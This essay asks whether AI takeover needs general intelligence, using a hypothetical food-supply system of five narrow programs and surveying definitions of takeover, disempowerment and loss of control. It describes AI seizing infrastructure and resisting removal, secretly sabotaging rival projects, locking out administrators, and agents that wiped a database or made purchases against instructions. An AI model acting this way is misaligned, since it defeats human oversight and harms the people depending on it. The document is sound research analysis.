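# Whether an AI takeover requires general intelligence: narrow systems, dependence and the definition of takeover

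## Narrow systems, general systems and the question about takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review of the debate, describes the familiar version, in which AI systems escape human control and pursue goals that clash with human interests, including human survival. According to the review, people who describe this scenario typically assume either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs well across a wide range of tasks as humans do, or a superintelligence that surpasses human cognition.

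Much of the software that keeps a modern country running can do only one job. If people came to depend on such software so heavily that they could not switch it off, they might end up about as powerless as if a superintelligence had defeated them. But calling this a takeover may be a mistake that only gives ordinary infrastructure a frightening name. A hypothetical case helps to tell which view is right.

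### The food-supply case

In a hypothetical country, five specialised programs manage the food supply. One forecasts how much people will buy, another orders stock from farms and importers, and the other three run the warehouses, route the lorries and clear the payments. No program can do another's job, and none represents people or politics. Their data are prices, quantities, addresses and times, with nothing about ministers, voters or who could switch the programs off. Shops and warehouses together hold enough food for six days of normal sales, or twelve days at half rations.

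The case comes in five versions.

1. People can replace the programs before the stocks run out.
2. People cannot stop the programs without causing a famine, but they can still change the programs' targets.
3. People can neither stop the programs nor change their targets.
4. The firm that owns the programs steers them, and threatens to withdraw them unless it gets its way.
5. A general AI agent seizes the programs and resists every attempt to remove it.

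A "target" is a setting such as which regions get deliveries first, how much waste to tolerate, or at what price to stop buying. In version 3, the engineers who understood those settings retired years ago, and nobody now can tell which change would empty the shops. The programs are the same as in version 1, and only the society around them has changed.

On an ordinary day the shelves are full in all five versions. The differences show up when somebody tries to change something.

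### What makes a system narrow

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, adds that a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, and that its scope is as predictable as that of conventional software even where its results are not. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. In the same way, the ordering program might order far too many onions, but it will not do anything except place orders.

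A general system can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks people do. "General-purpose AI" is a weaker term because it doesn't imply human-level ability. Official reports and EU law use it for models that perform a wide range of tasks. Aguirre uses it for systems that handle many tasks, including some they weren't trained for, and that can learn new ones as they operate. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts. He acknowledges that no individual human meets this standard.

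"Narrow" and "general" mark points on a scale, but some schemes treat them as two categories. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades performance on several levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", but divides breadth only into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to this two-way division and proposed five levels instead. A G.1 system masters a single task but can't transfer that ability even to closely related ones. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several different domains, G.4 the majority of human cognitive domains and G.5 all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, presents the two schemes side by side.

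Generality is also distinct from autonomy and intelligence, though people often conflate them. Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A system can have a lot of one and little of the others, and he defines full AGI as the case where all three are high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the DeepMind framework similarly grades autonomy on a separate axis, so how much supervision a system needs does not affect whether it counts as general.

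Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems from 0 to 5, and their scores show how far the properties come apart. Their "efficacy" combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so that control over a simulated board counts for less than control over a street. (They score a fourth property too, the complexity of a system's goals.)

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
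|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with software tools) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two chat models are old, and today's would presumably score higher. The car has more autonomy and more effect on the world than either chat model, but it is less general than both.

The five food programs would score much like the car, each getting G.1 or G.2 for generality. Their efficacy would be high, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the top mark for systems with comprehensive control over physical environments, such as controllers of critical infrastructure, and do not require breadth for it. But they also think that highly specialised agents may cause serious trouble in their own domain but are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. They give no data for this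 judgement, though it is surely right for most specialised software. Food is an exception because every other sector stops when people do not eat, so a failure there could spread across the whole economy even if the software were narrow.

### A narrow job does not prove a narrow system

Suppose the country replaces its route planner. The old one was an optimiser that could only plan lorry routes. The new one is a general-purpose language model with a page of instructions about lorries and a connection to the dispatch system. The customer may not notice the difference, but the old planner was narrow in competence, while the new one is narrow only in deployment. The new planner could also write code or summarise a contract, and only its instructions and connections confine it to lorries.

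By 2026 many products that do a single job run on general-purpose models. In April 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel described a new class of agents built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. One of their examples was a suite of Salesforce agents for handling customer tasks. They warn that the profile of a single model may vary hugely with the environment and tools that developers give it. A product's low score in its present job is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do in another.

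Some critics have made the opposite mistake, calling language models narrow because they learn largely by predicting words. Aguirre replies that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. A system's training task and job don't establish how broad its competence is, so somebody has to test it on other tasks to find out.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on safer designs for AI, describes two ways to build a system with narrow abilities. Developers can train it on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a generalist model, which means using the large model to train a specialised one. They can then also restrict the actions open to the system. Restricting actions alone makes only the deployment narrow, and whoever controls the system's connections can lift the restriction. The paper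 suggests that people might operate narrow agents safely if the limits on their abilities make loss of control (roughly, people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop AI systems) unlikely enough, but it cautions that several narrow AIs could collude.

In versions 1 to 4 of the food-supply case, the programs are narrow in competence by stipulation, because the case could not otherwise test whether takeover requires generality. If all five products ran on one general model and the country ended up helpless, someone who thinks takeover requires generality could fairly reply that a general system was present. The same caution applies to real incidents involving single-task products, at least until someone checks what the products run on. The five programs together are not a general system either, since they do only five jobs and a sixth job would need another program.

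### Existential risk and risk factors

Much of the concern about takeover comes from the thought that it could be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts his definition. Extinction would destroy that potential, and Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds two other ways to lose it: a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

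Even a dreadful famine in one country is none of these. The food-supply case would qualify only if the dependence covered most of the world and were permanent. Even then, it isn't obvious that well-fed people who cannot re-target their warehouses are living in a dystopia. The answer depends partly on the definition, and Greaves surveys several in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A catastrophe can be judged after the fact, by how things actually turn out, or beforehand, by how far an event damages humanity's prospects. On the first approach, a worldwide and permanent version 3 would count as a catastrophe only if the future did go badly. On the second, it might count from the day people lost the ability to change course.

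A lower bar is to count as an existential risk factor, which is a situation or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is war between great powers, which might push states towards using or developing weapons of mass destruction. Ord estimates that it contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, more than his estimate for all natural risks combined. Version 2 could plausibly be a risk factor too, though a much smaller one, because a government that cannot shut down its food system, even for a week, has fewer options when a war or a cyberattack comes.

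Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI well short of AGI already works this way. For example, if governments come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in an AI arms race, they may cut corners on safety, cooperate less and move closer to armed conflict. None of these steps requires a general system. However, theirs is a position paper that presents plausible causal paths as a hypothesis, so it supports the claim that narrow AI could raise existential risk but does little to show by how much.

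Ord's best-known figure for AI, a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe within a century, doesn't help there either. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) records how he reaches it. He multiplies about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that, if they do, they fail to stay in charge of their future. The estimate covers only the risk from something smarter than humanity, so any risk from the food programs would have to be counted separately.

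### Misuse, accident and structure

Risk analysts also sort harms by how they come about. For some time, they usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, while accident risks come from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses what they called structural risks, in which a technology does damage by changing the situation around it, even though nobody misuses it and it works as designed.

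Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. This explanation does not require the trains to have malfunctioned. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish structural risks from the others by asking whether the danger would go away if one person had behaved differently. A better-intentioned user would remove a misuse risk, and a more careful engineer would remove an accident risk. Changing one person's conduct would leave a structural risk roughly unchanged. Versions 2 and 3 of the food-supply case are structural by this test because they involve no malicious person and no bug. Version 5 is an accident if the agent's builders never intended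 the seizure, and misuse if somebody sent the agent to carry it out.

Version 4 is harder to classify. The owner's threat is plainly misuse, and a change of heart would end it. But the next owner could make the same threat, because the country would still depend on the programs. Real cases can be hard to classify for the same reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to work, although the crash looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors while the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accepts that the structural category overlaps with the other two,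 and warns that reserving it for risks where structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague.

Newer schemes keep the idea under different labels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and classes both enfeeblement and the concentration of power as systemic risks that accumulate. Versions 3 and 5 would probably fall into different categories under this scheme, though in both of them people have lost control of their food.

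### Two questions

The case raises two questions. The first is empirical and asks whether narrow systems could suffice, with something like version 3 arising on a large enough scale, and lasting long enough, to leave people as powerless as they are in version 5. The second is what we would call that outcome. "Takeover", "loss of control" and "dependence" are all candidates, and the choice affects which laws apply and which forecasts count the event.

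Whether version 3 could leave a country helpless is a separate question from whether that would count as a takeover. One person may accept that it would leave the country helpless but not call this a takeover, because no one would be taking control. Another may call it a takeover but doubt that version 3 could outlast the first determined attempt to run the warehouses by hand.

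## What counts as a takeover

Almost everyone who writes about AI takeover would apply the word to a superintelligence that overpowers all of humanity. Writers disagree about cases that lack some part of this, such as when people gave the power away voluntarily or the machines have no aim of ruling anyone. Some standard terms describe an ability to take over, while others describe the world afterwards, so writers who seem to disagree may be describing different stages of the same scenario.

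### From advantage to disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes his definition: an AI has this advantage once its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". An AI could hold this advantage for years without using it. Whether it has the advantage also depends on its opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be harder than destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

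Sotala proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. That is a sensible threshold for danger but not for takeover, since an AI could cause ten million deaths and have no power over the survivors.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. The concept therefore describes an outcome and does not imply AI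 or any seizure of power. It doesn't imply a single mind either. Bostrom would count a world whose advanced cultures had all come to share the same basic values, or one in which everybody followed a moral code that included favouring others who followed it. Under this definition, something without a mind of its own could conceivably rule the world.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a scenario in which people deploy capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. Because of problems with their objectives, some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and their combined effects permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, even if no single system takes control. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should always keep power, but he wants to avoid disempowerment that is "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost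 control over".

For Carlsmith, this differs from an ordinary technological disaster because a power-seeking system would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. The power-seeking is "unintended" only in the sense that the designers did not intend it. The systems seek power deliberately, as a means to their objectives.

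Other writers also describe takeover as adversarial. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, reasons that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals would try to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover as a loss of control to AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests and which may therefore prefer a world they fully control.

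"Takeover" also has a broader meaning that doesn't require a struggle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, expects "some form of AI takeover of key decision making processes" once transformative AI exists. It gives the familiar reason that AI systems would attempt a takeover because of how developers train them, but it also describes pressure on people to adopt AI-powered decision-making, perhaps strongest in the military. Popular usage is broader still, covering any route by which autonomous AI systems become able to override human decisions, including control of infrastructure and gradual economic dominance.

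Sotala's "gradual takeover" is a clear example of this broader kind. Companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand over functions to AI systems until everyone depends on them. The systems are narrow at first, but upgrades push some of them to general intelligence, and they gradually start making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built a lot around the systems, which bring in profits and are very good at giving people nice things.

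### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" in the strict sense. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2024) defines it as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. Bales mostly takes it for granted that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs.

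Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without people losing any, and that to assume otherwise confuses two kinds of power. *Power over* someone, in a sense he takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich, and the patients can then do more as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, meaning money, technology and other things that help with almost any goal, so it takes a further argument to show that people would lose power.

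Bales then distinguishes three things that could happen to people. The first is *domination*, which means someone else has illegitimate power over them. The power has to be illegitimate because a good basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they take, doesn't disempower players who have consented and who benefit. On a view associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Bales finds it fairly clear that very powerful AI systems would dominate people in this sense, so he concentrates on the harder question of whether they would actively dominate people.

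*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so that AI systems play the key role in how society develops. If a human dictator ran the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. People could be disenfranchised while living well. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

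Bales concludes that the most radical disempowerment requires extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. His arguments also suggest a rough order of the three forms by how much they assume, though he doesn't rank them himself. Potential domination follows almost directly once capable AI systems control crucial military and economic systems and use them to gain more power. Active domination needs a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI systems are capable enough to control people but not so capable that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance harmless. The argument for active domination is also simplest if force works better than trade, which is far from obvious, since people might retaliate with any AI systems they still controlled.

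Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement become plausible mainly if some AI systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A system with such a goal might keep acquiring resources until people had too few left to live well. It could do this without controlling anyone, so the Goldilocks zone would not matter.

The scope of a goal is different from the breadth of a system's competence. Bales compares a stock-trading system that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, with one that must advise on a single trade within the next minute. The first has a much broader goal, though both could be narrow systems, able only to trade. In two footnotes, Bales considers whether many systems with narrowly scoped goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. He sets this aside because the interactions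 would need a paper of their own. The possibility matters here because it resembles version 3 of the food-supply case, where people can neither stop the programs nor change their targets.

He is also sceptical that takeover will happen, because he considers the existing arguments for the strong assumptions speculative. He thinks the matter is unsettled, though.

### Five conditions

The definitions differ on who holds the power, whether the holder seized it, whether the holder sought it deliberately, how much it covers and whether it must be permanent.

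| Term | Who holds the power? | Must they seize it? | Must they seek it deliberately? | How much does it cover? | Must it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | An agent | No, the ability is enough | No | The whole world | No |
| Singleton | One top-level "agency", human or AI | No | No | Everything within reach | No, though it might last for ever |
| Disempowerment in Carlsmith | One or more AI systems | Yes | Yes | Nearly all of humanity | Yes |
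| Takeover in Bales | AI systems | Yes | Yes | Humanity, to varying degrees | Not specified |
| Gradual takeover in Sotala | Several AI systems | No | No | Eventually all decisions | Not specified |
| Broad usage, as in *The Economics of p(doom)* | AI systems | No | No | Key decisions | Not specified |

The line between seizing power and receiving it is less clear than the table suggests. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice it controls the company without having seized anything. Even Bales, whose account is stricter, thinks AI systems could gain power partly because people voluntarily hand them a lot of it.

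Giving power away may also be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI with goals that suit us, could turn out very well and might even increase our effective control over events. If so, calling every handover a takeover would condemn some arrangements that people had good reason to want. But a handover that began with consent can continue without it. In version 3, one generation willingly handed over the food supply when it could still have taken it back, but the next generation was never asked and can't reverse the decision.

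In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI systems does not meet this standard on its own, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The standard is reasonable for an existential catastrophe, which is also what Carlsmith is trying to assess. But it is too strict for a takeover, since an army that seizes the capital has taken over the country even if it loses power a year later.

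### Verdicts on the food-supply case

No version of the case is a takeover of humanity, because the programs feed only one country. To test the other conditions, suppose the same arrangement fed the whole world.

| Version | Decisive strategic advantage | Carlsmith's disempowerment | Bales's takeover | Broad usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can replace the programs in time | No | No | No | No |
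| 2. People can't stop them but can change their targets | No | No | No | Probably not |
| 3. People can do neither | No | No | No, a different kind of disempowerment | Arguably |
| 4. The owner uses them to make threats | Perhaps for the firm | No | No, people hold the power | Probably not |
| 5. A general agent seizes them and resists removal | Perhaps | Yes, if unintended and permanent | Yes | Yes |

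Version 2 isn't a takeover even by the broad test, because people still decide what the food system is for and the programs that run the infrastructure don't override anybody.

In version 5, the agent may or may not have a decisive strategic advantage. Hungry people would agree to many of its demands, but armies could storm the warehouses, and farmers could eat what they grow. Carlsmith's argument would not cover the seizure if somebody had sent the agent to seize the food and still controlled the agent. The seizure is clearly a takeover on Bales's definition, provided that the agent's control of food disempowers people.

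Version 3 comes closest to being a takeover on one definition but not another. Bales counts a world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it as a form of disempowerment, but not as a takeover. The people in version 3 are in a similar position with food. On the broad usage, though, their situation looks more like a takeover, because the programs now determine how the world distributes its food and no human decision can change that.

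The five programs are not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though a defender of the "takeover" label might also appeal to that concept. His "agency" can be as impersonal as a shared code, but the code must produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, and the programs coordinate only deliveries. They don't control taxes or territory. They don't prevent threats to their existence either. Fear of famine stops people from switching them off, but the programs would do nothing to hinder a team building a replacement.

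### Does a takeover need a taker?

In version 3, people have lost power over their food supply and no one seems to have gained it. Whether this can be a takeover depends partly on what power is.

If power is an ability that agents have, the answer seems to be no. On Dahl's account, power involves one party getting another to do something, and nobody in version 3 gets the citizens to do anything. The programs do have goals in a thin sense. Bales calls a system goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal, and the ordering program selects orders that keep the shelves full. But something that has taken power should at least be able to use it. The ordering program could never use people's dependence to get anything from them, because it has no information about people or about who could switch it off.

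Carlsmith's point about trying gives a more practical reason to require a taker. The citizens of version 3 can attempt to regain control as often as they like. Each failure may do harm, but they learn from it, and the programs do not adapt to block the next attempt, as the agent in version 5 does. Describing both cases only as AI takeovers would leave out this difference, which is the fact most relevant to regaining control.

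The looser definition also risks covering too much. A reader's comment under Sotala's post compares AI to the global economy, which people created and maintain but don't really control, and whose reactions they can't predict. If depending on something we can neither stop nor steer is enough for a takeover, then the economy took over long ago. Some people may accept that, but we would then learn little about AI from calling its role a takeover.

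By contrast, a tradition in social theory associated with Michel Foucault holds that power need not belong to anyone. It locates power in the institutions, habits and relationships that limit what everyone can do, including those at the top. On this view, power is plainly at work in version 3, because the arrangement determines who eats what and people adjust their lives to it. But nobody holds that power, so the question of who took over has no answer.

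A less radical reply is that version 3 does have power-holders, but they are in the past. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that a person who plants trees or poisons forests decides "possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". By that reasoning, the engineers who wrote the programs still have power over people who eat today. This power is odd, though, because the engineers can no longer use it, even to undo their own work.

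The best argument against requiring a taker is that people can lose power without anyone else gaining it. Of Bales's three forms, only domination needs a dominator. The other two concern what people can no longer do. A drought, for example, can leave farmers unable to feed their families without giving anyone power over them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Citizens may find it pedantic to ask whether anyone gained the power they lost.

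But this argument shows only that version 3 could be serious disempowerment, not that anything took over. Someone who thinks of power as structural can describe everything the citizens have lost without using the word "takeover", which would falsely imply that power has a new holder. So it seems better to say that version 3 involves disempowerment without a takeover. The main drawback is that people who watch only for a taker could fail to notice version 3 until they were already in it.

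This verdict depends on the programs staying as they are. Suppose the country replaced the ordering program with one that could predict attempts to bypass it and block them by changing its orders. The new program might still be limited to food distribution, but it would be working against the people who wanted to remove it. The more of this it could do, the more natural it would be to call it a taker.

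### When the taker is a firm

In version 4, a firm uses AI to take over, which is not an AI takeover on either Carlsmith's or Bales's account. Carlsmith counts corporations as human because people make up a central part of them, though he adds that this doesn't make them harmless. Bales likewise treats a group of humans using AI to seize power as a separate route to disempowerment.

The citizens may object that they have no more say under the firm than they would under the agent in version 5, and the firm does dominate them. If the ability to control people is enough for domination, the firm has dominated them since the day it could first have made its threat. But humanity as a whole has not lost its influence to AI, because the firm's owners are human and can change their minds, sell the firm or go to prison. The threat would be empty without the programs, but that does not mean the programs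 have taken over, just as rifles do not take over in a military coup that depends on them.

The case is harder if the owners take their orders from an AI. Sotala imagines Google relying on an AI for strategic advice. The advice makes the company so powerful that society can't stop it, and code written by the AI quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world. People still officially run the company, but Sotala classifies the AI as "confined but effectively in control". If the firm in version 4 made its threats on the advice of such a system, and nobody there dared to overrule it, this would be an AI takeover carried out through a human firm. None of the five food programs could be the adviser, because none of them can plan a negotiation or assess a government's weaknesses. The firm would need another system with much broader knowledge to advise it.

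## What counts as loss of control

"Loss of control" seems a better name for version 3 than "takeover" because it describes what people can no longer do, without implying that anyone else has gained by it. But researchers and lawmakers define the term in conflicting ways, and several of their definitions exclude the food programs no matter what the programs do.

In older industries, "loss of control" often means something modest. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, searched safety-critical sectors for a definition that would transfer to AI. In the car industry, drivers lose control when the car turns away from their intended path. In aviation the phrase can refer to a departure from the planned flight path, and in the nuclear industry to missing radioactive material. A driver who skids may recover a second later, and nothing is working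 against the driver's attempt to recover. Stix and colleagues found no suitable definition, partly because none of these sectors has yet had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

### What became of the passive kind

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separated active from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the distinction. In active loss of control, AI systems get round or oppose human oversight, either because somebody designed them to or because they behave in ways nobody intended. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, often because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure, and the decisions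 become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee properly. Version 5 of the food-supply case is active and version 3 is passive.

In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps a phrase from the 2025 edition, "no clear path to regaining control".

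These two tests can give different results. Suppose engineers knew exactly how to regain control of the food system, but doing so meant running it by hand for two months while thousands of people starved. That path is clear but extremely costly, so the case would count as loss of control under the main text but not under the glossary. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording left it unclear whether a very difficult but possible recovery would count. Under the newer main text, it does. This matters for dependence because people are usually stopped from switching off an essential system by the harm that would follow.

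The 2026 edition still defines passive loss of control, but a footnote limits the loss-of-control section to active scenarios. The glossary defines the passive kind as the broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance on it for decisions or "other important societal functions". For similar scenarios, the footnote refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy, which covers them only in part.

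The autonomy section is mostly about individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These results suggest how people could lose the skill or habit of checking a machine, but they provide little evidence about whether a society could replace the machine. Bengio and colleagues mention that many small losses of autonomy might add up to a societal one, but they call this highly speculative and note that researchers lack methods for measuring it.

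In their account, active loss of control requires AI systems to have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The food programs meet only the third condition, since they run critical infrastructure. They can't deceive anyone or plan around an obstacle, and they have no tendency to try. Version 3 arises anyway, because the engineers who understood the settings retired.

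Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss of control. They count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and the evidence came from systems available up to mid-2025. All eight are properties of an AI system, so tests of the food programs in version 3 might find none of them. To detect version 3, somebody would have to test the country, for example by asking its staff to change a delivery target.

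The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path back (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The definition includes "passively ceding control" as well as systems that actively undermine it. The agenda also describes a gradual route, in which AI systems slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. The 2025 version of the definition gave AGI as its example of an advanced system, but the 2026 version does not. However, the scope section limits "AI systems" to general-purpose ones throughout, and gives self-driving cars as an example of the narrow systems it excludes. Under this definition, people can therefore cede control passively, but only to a general-purpose system.

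### Three legal texts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the AI Act, uses "loss of control" for the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code's next sentence lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal (quoted in full in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Over-reliance isn't listed, but the Code's wording is that the risks "may" come from these sources, which leaves room for others. The definition doesn't require that control be hard to regain.

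California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, uses harm as the threshold for reporting loss of control. The "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it does not define loss of control further.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, instead defines a loss-of-control scenario by listing kinds of misbehaviour. An AI system meets the definition if it acts "contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, undermines people's means of supervising it or switching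 it off, or is unpredictable in some other way that harms humanity. Only the last item seems to require harm. Read literally, the definition therefore covers a chatbot that answers in French when its user has asked for English.

Stix and colleagues found a similar problem in the EU wording. They describe a coding system that wiped a production database after its users told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when asked only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct an AI system reliably. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters of the Code probably didn't mean to include such events, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. This is a sensible reading of the Code, but the senators' definition has no such limit.

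### Apollo's scale

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, with two axes, instead of choosing one definition. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it involves both stopping the AI system from taking more unintended actions and halting the damage it has already set off, but not repairing that damage. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones up again.

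They divide the scale into three regions:

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

To see where the scenarios in the literature fall, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. This gave them 40 scenarios. They then discarded those whose outcomes were too vague for an estimate of economic cost, which left 12. For six of these they found a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six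 they made their own rough calculations.

Each scenario's position on the scale is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion), so a cost of one dollar scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, all large costs score high, and even the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The line for strict loss of control marks an existential catastrophe, and they offer its position only as an illustration.

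Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. Two concern critical infrastructure, two concern engineered pandemics, and the others concern a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and mass manipulation. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports operate very slowly. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery is slow. The other four scenarios are strict because they all end in human extinction.

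Stix and colleagues could not work out persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes of the chart, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. They think the two values are close enough for these 12 scenarios, but the chart could not distinguish a severe harm that lasts a month from a milder one that lasts a century. They also infer from the empty region below 62 that "loss of control" doesn't refer to small events. I would give this inference little weight, because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI tend to choose dramatic ones.

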